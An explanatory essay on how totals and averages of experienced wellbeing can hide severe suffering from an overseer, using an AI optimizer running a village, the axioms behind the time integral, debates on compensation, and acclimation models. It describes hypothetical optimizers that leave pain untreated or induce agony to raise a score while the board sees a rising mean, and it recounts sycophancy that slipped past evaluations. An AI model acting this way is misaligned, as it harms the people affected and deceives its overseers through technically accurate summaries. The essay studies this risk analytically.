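# How aggregate welfare measures can hide episodes of severe suffering

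## What a welfare measure records and what an overseer sees

A welfare measure is a number that represents how well life is going for a group of people or animals. Governments use such numbers to compare policies, and scientists use them to compare medical treatments or ways of keeping farm animals. Most are totals or averages, which can rise even when some individuals suffer more than before, because gains elsewhere outweigh the added suffering. This is an old objection to adding up welfare, but it becomes more pressing when a machine chooses its actions to raise the number.

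Suppose the 100 residents of a village let an AI system plan their meals, work, sleep and medication, and told it to raise average wellbeing. A board of residents checks on it from time to time. On a scale from -10 to +10, where 0 is an experience that is neither good nor bad, the average has risen from 4 to 4.7, and the board is pleased. The average is correct and nobody has falsified anything, but the board does not know that every resident now spends two hours in every hundred in agony, at -10, while the other ninety-eight hours have improved from 4 to 5.

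The AI system here is an *optimizer*, a system that chooses actions to raise a welfare measure. The board is an *overseer*, a person or body that judges the optimizer by the measures that reach it.

No village works like this, but parts of the arrangement already exist. Parvez reports in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (2026) that these two personal agents can already access their users' emails, logins and calendars. Researchers have also made serious proposals to give AI systems a welfare score to maximize. In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) suggest an objective of the form R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is an aggregate flourishing score, and the weight β approaches 1 as AI makes goods abundant. F is a weighted sum of six kinds of wellbeing, so without safeguards a gain in one kind can offset a loss in another. They ask for such safeguards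 and say that their framework is not ready to run on its own as an AI's reward function. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the broader worry that a single objective can hide who gains, who loses and whether a loss can still be repaired.

The arithmetic goes back to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he put intensity and duration first among the circumstances that determine the value of a pleasure or a pain. He told legislators to weigh pleasures against pains for each person, then total the balances across everyone affected. Later economists mostly dropped this method and inferred "utility" from people's choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) revived the older sense as *experienced utility*, meaning how good or bad an experience feels. The paper illustrates the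 difference with a patient with profound amnesia who uses two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Because he never remembers the shock, he has no preference between the toasters, and his choices cannot reveal his pain.

### Rating a moment

Any welfare number built from experience loses information at each of three steps: rating moments, combining each individual's ratings, and combining the results across individuals.

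*Momentary wellbeing* is how good or bad an individual's experience is at one moment. Kahneman and colleagues call it instant utility, and they review experiments that measured it fairly directly. Patients undergoing a colonoscopy reported their discomfort every 60 seconds. Volunteers with a hand in cold water rated their pain on a meter from 0 (no pain) to 14 (intolerable pain).

National statistics are much coarser. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate, from 0 to 10, how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find what they do, how happy they felt yesterday, and how anxious they felt yesterday. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) reproduces these four questions. Even the two about feelings cover a whole day, so a respondent who spent twenty minutes of yesterday in agony has to combine those minutes with the rest of the day in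 a single rating before any statistician handles the data.

A minute-by-minute rating avoids that, but it still leaves out what kind of feeling it was and what caused it. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read (2024) doubts that such ratings always capture the whole feeling. The colonoscopy patients rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity. He also notes that the method needs only the level of feeling at each moment, not which events produced it. This makes measurement much easier, but it also means that a -10 from a kidney stone and a -10 from something the optimizer did look the same in the data.

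### Combining moments: Steady and Spiked

A *profile* is the list of one individual's momentary wellbeing over successive periods. Two profiles, each of 100 equal periods, will serve as the running example:

- **Steady** is +4 in every period. The total is 400 and the mean is 4.
- **Spiked** is -10 in 2 periods and +5 in the other 98. The total is 2 × (-10) + 98 × 5 = 470 and the mean is 4.7.

The total is a simple case of the *time integral*, which adds up momentary wellbeing over time, multiplying intensity by duration. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would trace a person's pleasure as a curve on a moving plane. The area between the curve and the zero line would be the quantity of happiness between two dates. Kahneman and colleagues derive the same rule from a few axioms. The *mean* is the total divided by the number of periods.

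In these examples, *severe suffering* is momentary wellbeing below -5, and an *episode* is an unbroken stretch of severe suffering in one individual. (Kahneman and colleagues use "episode" for any connected stretch of experience, including pleasant ones.) Steady contains no episodes, while Spiked contains one if its two bad periods are next to each other and two if they are apart.

The ratings in Spiked include any dread before the -10 and any bad memories after it, because these are themselves experiences and count in the periods when they occur. The +5 already takes them into account. A reader may still doubt that anyone who had been through a -10 would go straight back to enjoying life at +5. That is a fair question about whether Spiked could happen, but it is separate from how to score Spiked if it does.

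The first thing a total leaves out is the order of experiences. Kahneman and colleagues prove that under their axioms the value of a profile depends only on how much time the person spends at each level. Spiked therefore scores 470 whether the agony comes first or last, in one episode or two. Many people think order matters. *Well-Being and Time* describes two lives with equal sums of momentary wellbeing, one that improves from a miserable youth to a happy retirement and one that does the reverse. It predicts that most people would prefer the first.

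Adding up welfare scores also loses information about how they were distributed. A record of 2 periods at -10 and 98 at +5 would leave out only their order, and an overseer who read it would see the agony at once. But the total, 470, is the same as for a life with 100 periods at 4.7 and no suffering.

People tend to accept this sort of merging more readily within one life than between lives, since the same person bears the harm and gets the benefit. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that the doubts about simple addition sometimes apply within a single life too, and that we must therefore reject a common view of self-interest. If he is right, the fact that the same resident suffers the two hours and enjoys the ninety-eight does not settle whether merging them is acceptable.

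### Combining individuals

What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *Wellbeing in policy* (2020) describes the classical way to combine people's wellbeing scores, which is to add them up, counting every individual equally and treating every point on the scale as equally valuable. The resulting unit is the WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year. The UK government's manual for appraising public spending, the *Green Book* (2026), defines it as a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. Raising someone from 1 to 2 for a year yields one WELLBY, as does raising someone from 8 to 9, or ten people by a tenth of a point each.

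Adding up people's wellbeing requires a scale whose zero means no wellbeing. In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) compares wellbeing with temperature: two rooms at 2°C do not have a combined temperature of 4°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. For an average, it is enough that people's levels, and the gaps between levels, are comparable. The running example assumes a true zero. It also fixes the number of people and periods, so the total and the mean always rank the alternatives alike. They can rank alternatives differently when the population changes. For example, a newcomer who lives at +1 raises the village's total but lowers its mean.

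This step removes information about who had which experience. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, pictures the wellbeing of a country as a grid with a row for each person and a column for each time. His "people approach" first gives each life a value and then combines the lives. The "snapshot approach" first values the whole population at each moment and then combines the moments. Broome distrusts snapshots because they cannot show how long anyone lives. Two countries could look the same at every moment even though people in one live twice as long. A snapshot also does not show whether the person in agony today is the one who was in agony yesterday.

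An average can hide whether suffering is brief or concentrated. Brief suffering may be intense, but it is a small part of a life that otherwise goes well, while concentrated suffering fills most or all of a few lives. Three possible histories of the village of 100 people over 100 periods illustrate the difference. In the first, everyone has the Steady profile. In the second, everyone has the Spiked profile, with the bad periods staggered so that two residents are in agony at any time. In the third, the same two residents are at -10 throughout and the other 98 are always at +5.

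| | Everyone Steady | Everyone Spiked, staggered | Two people always at -10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all people and periods | 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean across people in any one period | 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Lowest mean of any one life | 4 | 4.7 | -10 |
| People who ever suffer severely | 0 | 100 | 2 |

The second and third villages contain the same ratings, 200 at -10 and 9,800 at +5, distributed differently. Broome calls someone who values a distribution by its total a "complete utilitarian", and such a person is indifferent between the two villages. Averaging each person's life reveals the suffering of the two people in the third village but hides that of all hundred in the second. Averaging each period hides the suffering in both. It would reveal the suffering in the second village only if everyone's agony came at the same time, because the average for two periods would then be -10.

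In real populations, low wellbeing is commonly concentrated in a small group of people. HM Treasury cites an estimate that around one percent of people in the UK scored low, from 0 to 4, on all four official wellbeing questions in 2014–2016. If everyone in that one percent lost two more points of life satisfaction, the national average would fall by 0.02, and a gain of slightly more than 0.02 for everybody else would offset this.

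### What reaches the board

By the end of the third step, the board has one number made from 10,000 ratings, while the optimizer may well have all 10,000. The Green Book warns officials that a single summary figure is not enough for a balanced judgement, and tells them to also consider risks and how costs and benefits fall on different groups. That is good advice for a department that still has the underlying data, but a board that receives only "4.7" cannot follow it.

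Overseers of AI systems have already had a problem of this general kind. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that turned out to be sycophantic, too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI later wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The parallel is loose, because the harm was flattery rather than pain, and OpenAI lacked a test rather than the distribution behind an average. Still, the people in charge had favourable summary figures that did not cover the problem.

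### Three ways to arrive at Spiked

A board that learned of the two bad periods would still need to know how the suffering came about before it could judge the optimizer. At least three different histories could have produced the figure of 470.

In one case, each resident has an illness that causes two periods of agony, which the optimizer could not have prevented, so Steady was not a possible outcome. The optimizer improved the other 98 periods from 4 to 5, which is as much as anyone could reasonably expect.

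In another, the suffering is *incidental*, meaning it is a by-product. The optimizer moved money from pain relief to better food and more leisure. Everyone's ordinary hours improved, but an illness that used to pass without much pain now hurts badly for two periods. The score would be higher without this agony, but the money needed to prevent it adds more points when spent on food and leisure. The pain of dental work is also incidental, because the dentist can repair the tooth just as well with an anaesthetic.

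In the last case, the suffering is *instrumentally induced*: the optimizer causes it because its later effects raise the measure. For example, agony might shift people's sense of what is normal, so that they find ordinary hours afterward better than they otherwise would. The two periods at -10 would then raise the other 98 from 4 to 5, and removing the agony would also remove the gain.

Baumann (2018) uses different categories in *A typology of s-risks*, which classifies ways suffering could occur on an astronomical scale. He separates incidental suffering from suffering that an agent wants to inflict, for example out of sadism or hatred, and from natural suffering, which no powerful agent causes. He counts suffering that serves as a means, as in painful experiments run to gain knowledge, as incidental because nobody wants the suffering itself. That makes sense if the question is about motives.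 An optimizer with a welfare score has no malice either, so Baumann's scheme would put the suffering it causes as a means in the same category as suffering from underfunded pain relief.

The two cases are very different for the board. If the suffering is incidental, a cheap painkiller would raise the score, so the optimizer has reason to distribute one as soon as it exists. But if the optimizer is causing the agony for its after-effects, a painkiller that removed those effects would lower the score, so the optimizer has reason to withhold it from the people in pain.

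## How totals and averages rise while severe suffering grows

The mean is the same whether the agony in Spiked comes from an unavoidable illness, from underfunded pain relief or from a deliberate plan. It depends only on how many periods get worse, how many get better, and by how much. Suppose a share p of the periods falls by L points and all the others rise by G points. The mean changes by G(1 - p) - Lp, so it rises whenever

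G(1 - p) > Lp, which is the same as p < G / (G + L).

Replacing Steady with Spiked lowers some periods from 4 to -10, so L is 14, and raises the others from 4 to 5, so G is 1. The mean rises as long as periods of agony make up less than 1/15 of the time, or about 6.7 percent. With six bad periods in a hundred instead of two, the mean would still be 4.1. With seven, it would be 3.95, which is below Steady's mean of 4.

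Each of the other 98 periods has to improve by only about 0.29 of a point to make up for two periods at -10. If the gains are large, the mean can rise despite a great deal of agony. A life with 29 periods at -10 and 71 at +10 has a mean of 4.2, which is still higher than Steady's.

Agony can also grow year after year while the mean keeps rising. Here is one way it could happen in the village:

| Year | Share of time at -10 | Level in all other periods | Mean |
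|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.5 | 4.36 |
| 2 | 2% | 5 | 4.70 |
| 3 | 4% | 5.5 | 4.88 |
| 4 | 6% | 6 | 5.04 |

A board that receives only the last column will see four good years in a row, even though the time spent in agony grew sixfold over that period.

The same inequality applies to people. If six of the 100 residents spent their whole lives at -10 and the other 94 rose from 4 to 5, the mean would again be 4.1.

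### Diluting a fixed amount of agony

The longer the record, the less a short episode of suffering changes the average. If two hours in a record of N hours are at -10 and every other hour is at +5, the mean is 5 - 30/N. Over a day the mean is 3.75, low enough that a board used to seeing 5 would probably ask what had happened. Over a week it is 4.82, and over a year 4.997. The two hours are equally bad in all three records, but a board that gets one figure a year would see only a drop of about 0.003.

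Adding contented people has the same effect. Suppose the village with two people in permanent agony and a mean of 4.7 takes in 100 newcomers. Of these, 99 live at +5 and one is always at -10. The number of people in agony rises from two to three, yet the mean rises to 4.775. The percentage of residents in agony falls from 2 to 1.5, so even a board that tracked that figure would be reassured.

### Why the order of the steps matters

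If a measure only adds up welfare, adding over time first or over people first gives the same total. The order matters when one of the steps does something other than add.

Suppose the board judges the village by its worst-off resident, but the optimizer first averages each life over time. If everyone is Spiked, every resident averages 4.7, and the village ranks above the one where everyone is Steady. A better rule for combining the residents' averages, such as giving extra weight to worse-off people, would not fix this, because all hundred averages are the same.

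The board could reverse the steps by taking each resident's lowest period first and then averaging across residents. Everyone Spiked now scores -10. But the village with two people in permanent agony scores 4.7, because the other 98 never drop below 5. This order therefore reveals the spikes but hides the permanent agony, while the original order does the opposite.

### The theory behind the time integral

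Adding up the welfare in a life before looking at its parts needs a justification, and Kahneman and colleagues give a careful one. They ask how to rank profiles of momentary ratings and set out conditions, or axioms, that the ranking should meet.

The first axiom is that adding time at exactly 0 does not change the value of a profile. This allows records of different lengths to be compared, but it rules out using the mean to compare them. Two periods at -10 have a total of -20 and a mean of -10. If 98 neutral periods follow, the total stays at -20 while the mean rises to -0.2. The theory therefore supports using the total, and supports using the mean only to compare records of equal length.

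The second axiom is that raising the rating of any moment never makes the whole worse. Improvements in ordinary hours can therefore count in a life's favour even if that life also contains agony.

The third axiom, which economists call *separability*, matters most. Under it, replacing a stretch of experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever comes before or after. Formally, if profile f is at least as good as profile g, then f followed by h is at least as good as g followed by h, and the same holds with h in front. An evaluator can therefore score a life piece by piece. The agony in Spiked takes nothing away from the other 98 periods unless it makes them feel worse, in which case their ratings would be lower. The tenth consecutive hour at -10 also counts as much as the first, even if the person in pain would say that ten unbroken hours were far worse than ten separate ones. A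 defender of the axiom would answer that if the tenth hour felt worse, it should have had a lower rating.

*Time neutrality* means that an hour at a given level counts the same whenever it occurs. Kahneman and colleagues assume part of this from the start, since they don't discount later experiences and they ignore the gaps between episodes. The rest follows from their axioms, which make the order of moments irrelevant. They argue that the total value of an experience, unlike a decision, isn't tied to a particular point in time. They add that discounting the future creates a bias towards actions with immediate benefits and long-term costs, including many self-destructive habits. But neutrality also allows an optimizer to place agony at whatever point in a life is most convenient.

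These three axioms do not yet produce the plain total. With a technical condition of continuity, they imply that the value of a profile is

∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is the rating at time t, and v is a function that converts ratings into values, never falls as ratings rise, and assigns 0 to 0. The function can be much steeper at the bottom of the scale than at the top. Suppose v leaves 4 and 5 as they are but turns -10 into -100. Spiked is then worth 98 × 5 - 2 × 100 = 290, well below Steady's 400. Any value for -10 lower than -45 would put Steady ahead.

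To get the plain integral, Kahneman and colleagues add a fourth axiom: raising two profiles by the same number of points for the same length of time never changes which is better. This makes v a straight line. Lifting an hour from -10 to -9 is then worth no more than lifting an hour from 4 to 5, so fourteen small improvements to ordinary hours cancel one fall into agony. They present the axiom as a simplification for cases where differences between ratings are meaningful. Spiked's lead over Steady depends on this axiom, and therefore on whether the gap between -10 and -9 is as large as the gap between 4 and 5.

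### What the integral gets right

A time integral of pleasure and pain reflects how long each lasts as well as how intense it is. Kahneman and colleagues consider an experience with one period of pleasure and one of pain. If the pain lasts ten times as long, the experience is good overall only if the pleasure is, on average, more than ten times as intense. They suspect that people who ignore duration misjudge such mixtures, and that this is one reason some addicts do not regret their addiction.

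Looking only at the worst moment instead would ignore how long the suffering lasts. It would rate sixty hours at -6 as better than a single hour at -7, though few patients would agree. An optimizer using that rule could prolong a painful procedure indefinitely to make its peak slightly milder.

The integral also allows painful treatment. Suppose a patient with a bad hip will spend the next 100 periods at welfare level 1 without surgery. With surgery, she will spend 2 periods at -8 and the other 98 at 5. Her total is 100 without surgery and 474 with it, so the integral is higher with the operation, which most patients and surgeons would also choose. A ban on all severe suffering would forbid it. Any replacement for the integral has to allow this operation, and this is hard because the patient's profile is very similar to Spiked.

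### Order, timing and independence

In *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, Mitrouchev (2023) examines each axiom of the theory and finds separability and time neutrality the most doubtful. He challenges separability with the example of John, who plays football and then has a beer. John rates the game 6 and the beer 7, for a total of 13. If he drinks first, he rates the beer 5 and the game -3, because he plays on a full stomach, for a total of 2. Since the order changes the total, Mitrouchev suggests that separability holds only for events far enough apart in time that neither affects the experience of the other.

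Kahneman and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. They agree that the order of events matters. For example, whether someone would rather spend the afternoon on a strenuous walk or with a book depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or at a computer. But their axiom is about ratings, which already reflect such influences. John's two afternoons contain different ratings, so they rightly get different totals. In a real counterexample, the same two ratings would be worth more in one order than in the other. People who prefer an improving life to a declining one with the same sum believe something like this, which contradicts the theory. Mitrouchev's remedy is also risky in cases of agony, because torture can spoil ordinary days decades later.

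Mitrouchev argues against time neutrality on the ground that people may have personal reasons to care more about some times than others. A man whose welfare is -2 when he gets up for work and 7 when he plays with his cat in the evening may care less about the morning. The best reply is an example that Mitrouchev himself cites from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of someone who cares about future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This person would choose a painful operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain. The man with the cat does have a reason, which is that he enjoys his evenings more, but the 7 already includes that. Unequal weights would not protect the residents of the village in any case, because if pain before breakfast counted half as much, the optimizer would have a reason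 to move pain to that time.

Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, and Read asks what that judgment would involve. One requirement he proposes is *personal independence*, which means that the stretch of experience could be inserted into a life without changing anything else in it. He has not been able to think of a stretch that meets this requirement, and says painful colonoscopies certainly do not. He provisionally concludes that a total may be a safe guide only when it covers a whole life.

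A defender of the integral can accept this and extend the record over a longer period. Spiked passes Read's test because its ratings are defined to include any dread and bad memories. Real records cover less time. If the board's figures stop an hour after the agony ends, they leave out any nightmares or relief in the years that follow.

### Whether good hours can make up for agony

An overseer could meet all of these objections and still get 470 for Spiked. That leaves the moral question of whether a slightly better life the rest of the time can make up for two hours of agony.

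Few people deny that one part of a life can compensate for another. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, give the example of a dentist visit, which is unpleasant but spares the patient something worse later. But the patient accepts pain to avoid greater pain, while the villagers get agony in exchange for somewhat nicer ordinary hours. One can consistently approve of the first exchange and reject the second.

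Some philosophers go further and hold that no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. *The weight of suffering* (2022) argues for a view of this kind about populations from two premises. The first is that adding any number of happy lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living are added with them, even if those lives are only barely bad. The second, which rejects the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, is roughly that some number of terrible lives is worse than any number of barely bad ones. With some structural principles, it follows that no happy population can compensate for those terrible lives. Simply adding up welfare conflicts with the second premise, because 201 people at -0.1 have a total of -20.1, which is worse than the total of -20 for two people at -10.

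If agony can never be outweighed, a person should give up any amount of pleasure for the smallest reduction in the risk of it, and should perhaps never cross a busy road to see a friend. There must also be a point on the scale where happiness can outweigh a pain but not a slightly more intense one. The continuity condition of Kahneman and colleagues excludes such a jump, but their function v can still represent a view that is nearly as strict. If v turns -10 into -1,000 and leaves 4 and 5 unchanged, it takes more than 2,008 periods at 5 instead of 4 to outweigh two periods of agony. Spiked would then be the worse record over 100 periods, but the better one over a long enough time.

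### Compensation between people

Some economists use the time integral as the first step in arguing for adding up wellbeing across people. Fryxell (2019), in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, derives an integral from people's preferences over experiences, then uses an ethical postulate to derive a sum across individuals. *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025) starts from lifetime wellbeing as an integral and derives the utilitarian sum from impartiality and dominance conditions that it describes as remarkably weak.

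Many philosophers accept adding up welfare over time within one life but reject adding it up across different people's lives. John Rawls objected in 1971 that utilitarianism applies to society a principle of choice suited to one person, and so ignores the distinction between persons. Robert Nozick argued that when others use a person for their own benefit, that person gets no greater good in return and has no other life.

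Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, use two children with poor sight, Albert and Bob, to distinguish a risk someone faces for their own benefit from one they face for another person's. Each child's wellbeing is 0.8, on a scale where 1 means excellent vision. A stranger can prevent an unpredictable natural event or let it happen. In the first version, the event gives Albert an even chance of rising to 1 or falling, say to 0.7, and doesn't affect Bob. The stranger can let it happen and truthfully tell Albert that it was the best bet for him. In the second version, Bob has the chance of rising to 1, and Albert has only the risk of falling to 0.7. The stranger can then tell Albert only that he faced the risk for Bob's sake. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that, for some sizes of loss, letting the event happen is justifiable in the first version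 but wrong in the second. A utilitarian cannot agree, because the expected total is 1.65 in both versions if the stranger lets the event happen, and 1.6 if the stranger prevents it.

The two villages with a mean of 4.7 differ in the same way. In the village where everyone is Spiked, each resident who suffers also gets the better hours. In the other, two people are always at -10 and the remaining 98 get all the better hours. Someone who believes that only a sufferer's own gains can compensate for their suffering might accept the first village but would have to reject the second.

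Chappell and Meissner defend adding up benefits and costs across people. They argue that the demand for compensation rests on egoism, since it assumes that benefits to others give nobody a reason to bear a cost. They also cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who point out that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts imposing a cost on one person for another's benefit. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a veto over every loss, but a weaker defence of the village. High earners usually remain better off than the people their taxes help, while the two residents in agony are far worse off than everyone who gains.

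Their other argument comes from Parfit. Suppose we would rather give one person an extra year of life than give any number of others an extra minute each. In a community of just over a million, making that choice once for each member gives everyone one more year, while choosing the minutes every time would give everyone about two. Refusing to add up small benefits therefore leaves everyone worse off. Chappell and Meissner extend this to a single choice, on the grounds that its value does not depend on the other choices. But in the repeated case, each person gives up the year once and gains a minute from every other round, so they are compensated within their own life. In the village, the same two people lose every time, and a critic has no reason to accept that this difference is irrelevant.

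Chappell and Meissner also discuss T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped in a television station's transmitter room. Sparing him an hour of severe pain would mean interrupting a football match that a great many viewers are enjoying. Most people would interrupt it however many were watching. Parfit thinks this is because Jones is much worse off than the viewers and so has a stronger claim. Chappell and Meissner reply that if Jones's pain has any finite weight, some enormous audience would outweigh it, and that people's intuitions about numbers of that size are unreliable. They are probably right about the intuitions, but the village example doesn't depend on enormous numbers. The village has a better mean than Steady with forty-nine contented people for each one in agony.

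A utilitarian can also appeal to what people would agree to in advance. Suppose the optimizer proposes a draw that will put exactly two residents at -10 for life and the other 98 at +5. Each resident's expected level is 4.7, which is better than 4, so on expected wellbeing alone everyone should vote for the draw. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey warn that following each person's expected interest may be wrong when a gamble will leave some people worse off than others. In the case of Albert alone, nobody knows whether there will be a loser, whereas the board that approves this draw knows there will be two but not who they will be.

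## Why maximizing pleasure can favour causing suffering

An optimizer has a reason to produce Spiked only if the agony itself improves the hours that follow. Mathematical models of pleasure and laboratory experiments on pain suggest how this could happen.

### Acclimation, satiation and relief

*Acclimation* means that a person's reference level drifts towards recent conditions, so their experience depends on change. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services* (Roels, 2019) gives the example of a shop at 70°F, which a customer enjoys more after coming in from the cold. *Satiation* means that enjoyment fades as someone has more of the same thing. A steak gives more pleasure to a hungry diner than to one who has just finished a filling starter. *Relief* is the pleasure of escaping something bad. Acclimation is enough to produce it, because someone who has got used to bad conditions feels the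 return to normal as an improvement.

Roels reviews mathematical models for arranging concerts, spa treatments and other services so that customers leave satisfied. The basic equations are the work of Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*. What a person feels in a given period is

u = v(x - r + s) - v(s).

Here x is the condition supplied in that period, such as the warmth of a room or the quality of a meal, r is the reference level, and s is satiation. The function v turns differences from the reference level into feelings. It rises with its input and gives 0 for 0. (In the theorem of Kahneman and colleagues, v had a different job, which was to turn feelings into values.) The reference level then moves:

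r(t+1) = a·x(t) + (1-a)·r(t).

The acclimation rate a lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person never gets used to anything, and at 1 they compare each period only with the one before. Satiation follows a similar rule, s(t+1) = g·(x(t) - r(t) + s(t)), where g is the share of satiation that lasts into the next period.

If conditions stay the same, r catches up with x and the person ends up feeling neutral, however good the conditions are. A high total is therefore hard to sustain. For example, if v leaves differences unchanged and a is 0.5, the optimizer would have to improve conditions by 2 points every period to keep a person feeling +4. Once it can't improve conditions any further, it can still raise them by first making them worse.

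Satiation also means that deprivation can increase later pleasure. Someone who has gone without for a while has a negative s, which Baucells and Sarin call craving. In their numerical examples, v is the square root of a gain, or minus 2.25 times the square root of a loss. One unit of consumption therefore gives a utility of 1 to a person in a neutral state and 2.25 to a person with a craving of one unit. They conclude that "to experience peak utility one must have some deprivation", and give the example of a warm shower after a long hike in cold weather.

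Baucells and Sarin also work out how to spread 100 units of consumption so that the best single moment is as good as possible. Consuming everything in the last period gives a peak of 10. Consuming 26 units, then nothing for four periods, then the other 74 gives a peak of 12. But the four periods without consumption are unpleasant. With the same parameters, the worst of them scores -5.4, and the plan's total is about 6.4, compared with 10 for the simpler plan. So an optimizer would impose the deprivation if it maximized the peak, but not if it maximized the total. Baucells and Sarin doubt that it is rational to plan for the peak.

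### One episode of agony

The total has its own weakness, as a made-up example shows. Suppose v leaves differences unchanged, so that u = x - r. Satiation then cancels out, because the formula both adds and subtracts s. The model runs for ten periods, with a = 0.5 and a starting reference level of 0. Conditions stay at 0 except in period 1, when x falls to -10.

| Period | Condition x | Reference level r | Felt utility u |
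|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -10 | 0 | -10 |
| 2 | 0 | -5 | +5 |
| 3 | 0 | -2.5 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | -1.25 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | -0.63 | +0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | -0.02 | +0.02 |

In period 2 conditions are back to normal, but the person's reference level has moved halfway towards agony, so normal feels like +5. The relief then halves each period as the reference level recovers. It adds up to 9.98 over periods 2 to 10, so the total is about -0.02, although the minimum is -10. An overseer who saw only the total would think that almost nothing had happened.

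The same reasoning works for a fall of any size D in any period t of a record that lasts T periods. The fall costs D at once. It also lowers the next reference level by aD, which makes the next period feel better by aD. The period after that feels better by a(1-a)D, the next by a(1-a)²D, and so on to the end of the record. These gains sum to D[1 - (1-a)^(T-t)], which leaves a net cost of

D(1-a)^(T-t).

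The same result can be reached more simply. Each period moves the reference level by a times what the person feels, so the total of all feelings equals the overall change in the reference level divided by a. For a given a, the total therefore depends only on where the reference level starts and ends. If the level has recovered by the end of a life, the total will barely reflect early episodes of severe suffering, however many there were.

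The effect of a fall therefore depends heavily on when it happens. With a at 0.5, a ten-point fall lowers total pleasure by 0.02 if it comes in the first of ten periods, 0.31 in the fifth, 5 in the ninth and 10 in the last. A longer record has the same effect as an earlier fall. If people acclimate more slowly, with a at 0.1, a ten-point fall in the first period lowers total pleasure by 3.9 over ten periods but only 0.0003 over a hundred.

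In this version the relief always falls slightly short of the agony, so the optimizer has no reason to cause the agony for its own sake and almost no reason to prevent it. Suppose that leaving a resident's pain untreated in period 1 saves enough money to improve conditions by 0.1 in period 10. The resident has no time to acclimate to this improvement, so it counts in full and the total rises from -0.02 to +0.08. The optimizer would leave the pain untreated. If people did not acclimate, the later benefit would have to be worth more than 10 to justify that choice.

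### When relief falls short, and when it does more than repay

In the example, a loss and a gain of the same size count equally. Many economists believe that losses weigh more, a pattern they call *loss aversion*. If losses count double, the agony counts as -20 while the relief still adds 9.98, so the episode's total is about -10. A ten-point fall would have the same total for a person who never acclimated and felt losses and gains equally. Loss aversion of this strength therefore cancels the discount on early agony, and the total again matches the ordinary time integral.

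Roels proves a more general result of this kind. He assumes that people acclimate fully within one period, do not become satiated and give every moment equal weight. He also assumes that a loss feels at least as strong as an equal gain, and that one large gain feels no better than the same gain in two parts. Under these conditions, the best order for a fixed set of activities is a steady rise, because the gain from climbing back never outweighs the loss from dropping first.

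The assumption of full acclimation matters here because gradual acclimation splits relief into many small gains. On a curve that flattens out, these feel better than one large gain equal to their sum. The table applies Baucells and Sarin's square-root curve, with losses multiplied by 2.25, to the same ten-period episode. Figures are rounded.

| How changes feel | Agony | Relief afterwards | Total |
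|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion, a = 0.5 | -10 | +9.98 | -0.02 |
| In proportion, losses doubled, a = 0.5 | -20 | +9.98 | -10.02 |
| Square-root curve, losses × 2.25, a = 1 | -7.12 | +3.16 | -3.95 |
| Square-root curve, losses × 2.25, a = 0.5 | -7.12 | +7.30 | +0.18 |

In the last row, the episode raises the total even though losses count more than twice as much as gains. If conditions otherwise stayed fixed at 0, an optimizer maximizing this total would cause the agony, and would have a reason to cause it again once the relief had worn off. This is a pure case of instrumentally induced suffering, because the optimizer saves no money and gains nothing else beyond the higher total.

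How seriously to take this depends on the curve. A square root implies that a fall four times as deep feels only twice as bad. That may be roughly right for meals or hotel rooms, but it is hard to believe for pain near the bottom of the scale, where each further step down seems, if anything, to matter more. If every point of loss felt equally bad, the agony would count as -10 and the same relief as +7.3, so the episode would lower the total by 2.7.

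A second doubt concerns the acclimation rate, a. If a is 0.5 and feelings are proportional to change, someone whose conditions stay at -10 feels -10 at first, -5 in the next period and only -0.3 by the sixth. The two villagers in permanent agony would soon feel nearly neutral. People with untreated kidney stones don't experience pain this way. Baucells and Sarin allow for such cases by letting a differ between goods. They suggest it is small for food, shelter, clothing, sleep and social relationships, which they call basic goods. Freedom from severe pain seems to belong on that list.

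A small a helps little when the record is long. At a = 0.02, a ten-point fall in the first period lowers the total by 8.3 over ten periods, but by only 1.35 over a hundred. The relief is spread so thinly that no resident would notice it in any given hour, yet the total counts all of it. The full loss remains in a long record only if people never acclimate to severe pain.

### What service designers do with contrast

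Researchers on business operations have used these equations to ask how a company should order the parts of an experience. They usually maximize the customer's satisfaction at the end, which gives recent moments more weight than early ones, so their results do not carry over directly to a plain total. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, find that a short experience should rise from the worst activity to the best, with most of the time going to the best activities. A long experience should start well, get worse and finish strongly. Most of the time should go to the activities with the lowest level of service, because a long low stretch makes the final climb steeper.

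If this advice for long experiences were applied to a life, the low stretch would take up most of that life, mainly to make the ending feel better.

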